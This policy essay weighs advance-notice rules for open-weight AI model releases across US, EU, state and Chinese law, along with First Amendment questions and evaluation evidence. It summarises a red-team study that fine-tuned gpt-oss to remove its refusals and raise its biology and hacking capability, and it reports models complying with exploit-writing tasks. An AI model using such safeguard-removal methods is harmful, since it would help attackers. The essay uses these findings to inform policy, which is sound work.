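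Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, with a short grace period in some cases. Meta, then the best-known US developer of open-weight models, declined to sign in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers must publish a report by the day they deploy such a model, including when they release its weights openly. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but they don't have to disclose upcoming releases in these summaries.

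New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has the same transparency requirements, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 that adds outside audits. In a comparison through June 2026, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

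In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The controls apply when a listed technology is exported, so a developer releasing a listed model's weights worldwide for the first time would seem to need permission, though through the simplified process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If officials apply that rule to open releases, it would be close to a notification duty.

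| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | When the developer must act | Does it reach open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Voluntary | Cyber capability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Reportedly not |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Training sets coverage; deployment triggers the report | By the time of release | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | Training computation, or designation by the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing it will | Yes |
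| California SB 53 | In force | Training sets coverage; deployment triggers the report | By the time of release | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Due in force January 2027 | Largely as in California | By the time of release | Yes |
| China's export controls | Draft, with interim registration | Export of a listed technology | Before export | Yes, with a simplified process; existing public releases exempt |

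### Which legal powers could support a US duty?

An agency could probably use the Defense Production Act, the basis for BIS's 2024 proposal, to ask a company for its planned release date. But the power to ask doesn't obviously include the power to make the company wait 30 days after answering. The agency would also have to explain why it needs to know about publication, as opposed to production, to assess the defense industry. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which makes an ambitious reading riskier. The relevant part of the Act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

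Export control law is more forceful. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that posts weights publicly can't check nationality at all, so a similar directive would amount to a ban on publication if it applied to open weights.

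Export controls might not apply to openly released weights, because Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations exclude most software and technology that someone has published without restricting further distribution. Posting the weights could itself take them outside the rules. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, calls the problem "effectively unsolvable" because nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication.

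BIS could still require notice before publication, because the exclusion for published material is part of its own regulations, and it has already made an exception for encryption source code. For AI, it would add a class of model weights to its control list, keep those weights under control even after publication, and lift the control for anyone who files a notice. BIS could act quickly because Congress has exempted export rules from most of the usual rulemaking procedures. But a developer who failed to file would face a licensing requirement, which makes the scheme easier to challenge in court than a simple reporting rule.

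A new statute would be the most secure legal basis for a notice requirement. Congress could make publication the trigger for the duty, fix the length of any wait and set suitable penalties, without relying on a strained reading of an older law. It could also limit officials' use of other powers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out a directive like the one in June if officials gave that reason for it.

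### Are weights speech?

Any of these routes could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to stop people from speaking or to make them speak. Analysis of such a challenge usually starts with two cases about encryption.

Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was expression because cryptographers use such code to exchange ideas. It found the licensing system an unconstitutional prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before it happens) because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt route to court. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then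 loosened its rules, and the courts never issued a final ruling on the question, so the panel's reasoning may persuade other courts but does not bind them.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. It added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may regulate this function if the rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary, a test called intermediate scrutiny. Because the export rules at issue had changed, the court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new ones without deciding whether the old ones were valid.

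Both decisions concerned code that people write and read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they function mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On this view, a court would require the government to show little more than a rational basis for regulating a release.

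An article in Lawfare takes the opposing view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to be "pure speech" that the government can restrict only for the most compelling reasons. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related case for a model's outputs, based on the public's right to receive information and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that companies make protected editorial choices when they select what to show. He argues that AI firms make similar choices when they pick training data and set guardrails. In the NTIA consultation, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models.

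Barthold's argument doesn't settle whether weights are protected, since a court could protect an essay that a model writes without protecting the file that produced it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* questions whether even outputs are protected, because ChatGPT can express opinions that nobody at OpenAI holds, but it accepts that weights may have some constitutional protection. The fact that humans can't read weights doesn't clearly rule out protection, either. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court treated machine-readable code as speech while upholding limits on what it could be used for. If judges follow the code cases, they seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny, but no appeals court has had to decide whether weights are speech.

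### Why notice may be easier to defend than a license

A licensing requirement lets an official prevent publication, and courts presume that prior restraints on speech are invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must act by a short fixed deadline, a judge must promptly review the decision, and the government must bear the burden of proof. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

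A notice that a company can send on the day of release does not stop the release. The encryption email rule worked this way, and no court struck it down, though no appeals court upheld it either. But requiring a notice raises a separate problem because it compels the company to write something, which is speech even if the weights are not. Courts are more tolerant of rules that make a business state plain facts, such as a release date, a web address or the amount of computation used. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report to the state on how they handled hate speech and disinformation, partly because the reports went beyond such facts. Developers could make the same objection to a notice that had to include their opinion of a model's dangers.

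A requirement to register before speaking can be unlawful even when officials have no power to refuse registration. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the punishment of a union organizer who had given a speech in Texas without first registering with the state, even though the state granted registration almost automatically. A developer would cite this case if a court accepted that weights are speech. The government would reply that it was regulating the weights as a powerful tool, not for any ideas they might express.

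A mandatory waiting period is more restrictive than a notice requirement but less restrictive than a license, so its length matters. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit struck down a Dearborn, Michigan, rule that required marchers to apply for a permit 30 days ahead, finding the period longer than the city needed. A wait may be easier to justify for model releases, because companies plan them months in advance and testers need time to work, whereas marches often respond to current events. The government would still have to show why it needed 30 days instead of ten.

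## Would advance notice reduce risk, and at what cost?

Advance notice reduces risk only if the rule covers the dangerous model, the notice arrives early enough, testers find the danger, and someone acts on the finding by fixing the model, delaying its release or preparing defenses. Otherwise, the release goes ahead much as it would have without the rule.

Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a duty covers half of all dangerous open releases, notice comes in time for 90% of those, testers find the danger in 60% of the models they get in time, and someone acts usefully on half of the findings:

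0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.135

The duty would then help with 13.5% of dangerous releases. If every notice arrived on time, that would rise only to 15%, while raising coverage from 50% to 80% would increase it to almost 22%. Nobody knows the real values, but for a US rule, coverage looks like the weakest step.

### The leading open models are Chinese

A duty to notify government before release could miss the models that matter most if, like the 2024 BIS proposal, it did not apply to foreign labs without a US entity. The strongest open-weight model in June 2026 was probably GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body. A month later, another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 on government hacking tests.

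Congress could try to close the gap by putting the duty on American websites that host weights, such as Hugging Face. But developers can post the same files elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen team put a model on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, in August. If Hugging Face had to wait to post a model, Americans could still download it from ModelScope.

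China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If Beijing applied these controls to open weights, they might produce some warning, but it would go to Chinese officials, who would have no duty to pass it on.

For now, a US notification requirement would mostly cover models less capable than ones already available for download, so releasing them adds less risk. The requirement would cover more of the leading open models if American companies retook the lead, as the administration wants. Drafters could allow a short filing for models that test no better than those already public.

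### How much warning is there already?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. Testers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it, and on the network attacks it matched one released almost seven months before it. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

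The lag between closed and open models weakens the case for notice, because defenders have already had months to see what closed models can do. They might learn little from an extra 30 days' warning about an open model with the same abilities. They would learn when attackers could use those abilities without a company monitoring their accounts, but a sensible defender would have started preparing well before then.

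On the other hand, a shorter lag leaves less room for delay, and an average lag can't be used to pinpoint the month when open models will catch up. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the four-to-seven-month lag had held, open models would have caught up with them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether this would happen. It also tested only cyber skills, so its estimate doesn't show how long the lag is in biology.

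Some developers already release a hosted model before its weights, which leaves time when testing could take place. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23, 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by November 4, and the company published them that day. Outsiders therefore had 12 days to test the hosted model before anyone could download it.

Government testers had used a similar gap in July. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, though no law required it to wait. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A week was enough for a useful first look, but the institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December.

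A notification duty would make such gaps reliable, at least for the developers it covers. Testers could also get the weights themselves under such a duty, which would let them retrain the model.

### What can testers find before release?

OpenAI ran that kind of test on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

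The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it for biology by teaching it to search the web and giving it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text.

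The biology results show why testers need to modify a model, since testing only the release version would have badly underestimated what the weights could do. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

Even so, the retrained model was little better than models people could already use. In OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one benchmark and lost on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model tested with web access. The extra hacking training made little difference. No version beat o3, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints.

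OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking either.

This was good evidence for a release decision in August 2025, but it could not show how capable the weights might later become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was fairly small and their tools basic. Many of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, and better software around the same model might fix some of them. Attackers can also try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level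 ones. Making that many attempts on a live system would risk detection, but it would be feasible for an attacker searching downloaded code for flaws.

They also warned against considering only marginal risk. A series of open releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step. So the short filing suggested above for models no better than public ones would need an absolute limit.

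After GLM-5.2 was released on June 16, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and tested the model on its own servers. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4% of the goals, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks used to check its safeguards.

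The evaluation also shows why an agency might not want to rely on a developer's own results. Z.ai had published no results on hacking or safeguards, so a notice limited to existing results would have covered neither. Z.ai had also placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Independent testing can therefore make a model look either more or less alarming.

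But CAISI did not retrain GLM-5.2 or remove its built-in safeguards. Anyone with the weights can do both, so CAISI described its misuse results as a lower bound. Its test measured how the published model behaved, whereas the gpt-oss study estimated what a model could do after a capable attacker modified it. CAISI's test also came too late to affect the release, although defenders could still use the results.

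The Kimi K3 test took place before the weights were released but shared the first limitation. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. (CAISI's earlier figure for GLM-5.2 was 21.4%, so gaps of a few points between reports don't mean much.) K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

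### Would anyone act on the finding?

The people who tested gpt-oss worked for the company that decided whether to release it, and their results contributed to that decision. The two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights anyway (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Publishing them may have been reasonable, since K3 was well behind the best closed models, but officials who disagreed could not have stopped it.

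Developers can also act on their own tests. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training, then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. A version trained with the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, but a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still a capable hacking tool. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a standard that allows more capable releases as the best existing models improve.

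Testers with the weights could have used those 12 days to find out how cheaply someone could train the missing skill back in. The gpt-oss study gives some reason to doubt that removing training data achieves much. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training the model and found no substantial effect on its biology scores.

The most dependable benefit of notice is time to prepare defenses, because this doesn't require the developer's cooperation. If testers learn that a model is good at exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, software makers can start fixing such flaws before the weights are released. A month's notice is useful for that, though many organizations install fixes slowly. It is much less useful against a biological threat, because developing new vaccines and improving disease surveillance take far longer. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic,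 notice would do little unless it led the developer to change the model or hold it back.

### What would it cost?

Opposition to limits on open models grew more organized in 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24, had more than 270 signatories by August 3. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend and that Anthropic had not signed. The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools to match those of attackers. They accept that the risks are "real and distinct" and that developers lose control after release, but they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions".

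The letter doesn't mention notification, so signing it doesn't imply opposition to a notice rule. OpenAI signed it and two months later asked Congress to make deployment conditional on evaluations. The letter's call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is harder for advocates of notice to accommodate. If that means waiting until someone has been hurt, it is a poor fit for open weights, which nobody can recall after release. But if harm demonstrated in testing counts, a notification duty could help supply the evidence.

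The most direct drawback would be delay. A 30-day wait is between a seventh and a quarter of the lag AISI measured, so an American open-weight developer could lose a noticeable part of its competitive position against Chinese rivals who don't have to wait. A US company could soften this by earning money from its own hosted service during the notice period, as Moonshot did when it let customers use both Kimi models while the weights were still private. That wouldn't help a university without a hosted service, or a hospital that has to run the model on its own machines.

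Small and academic developers could not afford a study like OpenAI's, which used in-house training methods, specialist biology data and a lot of computing power. A rule requiring such a study from every developer would in effect limit open release to rich companies. The government could instead ask small developers for a short notice and do any expensive testing itself. A high computation threshold would exempt most small developers entirely.

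Modified models are harder to regulate. People have published many "uncensored" versions of open models, and requiring a separate notice for each would overwhelm the agency. But K3.1 Pro is itself a further-trained version of K3, so exempting every modification would also exempt some major releases. One answer is to have testers retrain the original model aggressively, as OpenAI did. Their results would then cover ordinary modifications, and only developers who spent more than a set amount on further training would have to file a new notice. The agency would need to revisit those results as training methods and tools improved.

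Companies also worry about leaks. The release date isn't much of a secret for a company like Moonshot, which announced its own 12 days ahead, but test results are more sensitive. Confidentiality rules would help, but the routine notice should also be short so that officials hold less information that could leak.

The government probably couldn't test every model it received. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the format CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, and retraining such a model takes far more hardware than running it. Private firms could do some of the work. For instance, the security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, though K3 produced no verified solutions on the hardest set. If the notice period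 ends on a fixed date, a shortage of testers won't extend the developer's wait, but the public will bear the drawbacks of the delay and gain little safety.

It is reasonable to fear that a notice requirement will become a licensing requirement, because an alarming test result will create pressure to extend any waiting period. Congress could set fixed deadlines and an expiry date for the statute, but neither would stop a later Congress from adding a government veto over releases.

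### A trade instead of a duty

Leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese copying of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute think tank in October 2026, proposes that any lab claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

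This proposal addresses the coverage problem by increasing the supply of American open models instead of trying to regulate Chinese ones. A published release schedule would also give officials more warning than a 30-day notice. But the proposal would be stricter than a notification duty for the labs that joined, because a model that failed its evaluation would stay closed.

It would also leave out any lab that didn't want the antitrust protection, most likely including companies that already publish open weights and have little reason to bargain for permission to cooperate. Labs that did join could have an incentive to let a model fail the evaluation, because they could then keep their antitrust protection without publishing the model. The Manhattan Institute observes that the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that others will copy them. The evaluators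 would therefore need a fixed standard and some way to tell a dangerous model from one that a lab had deliberately let fail.
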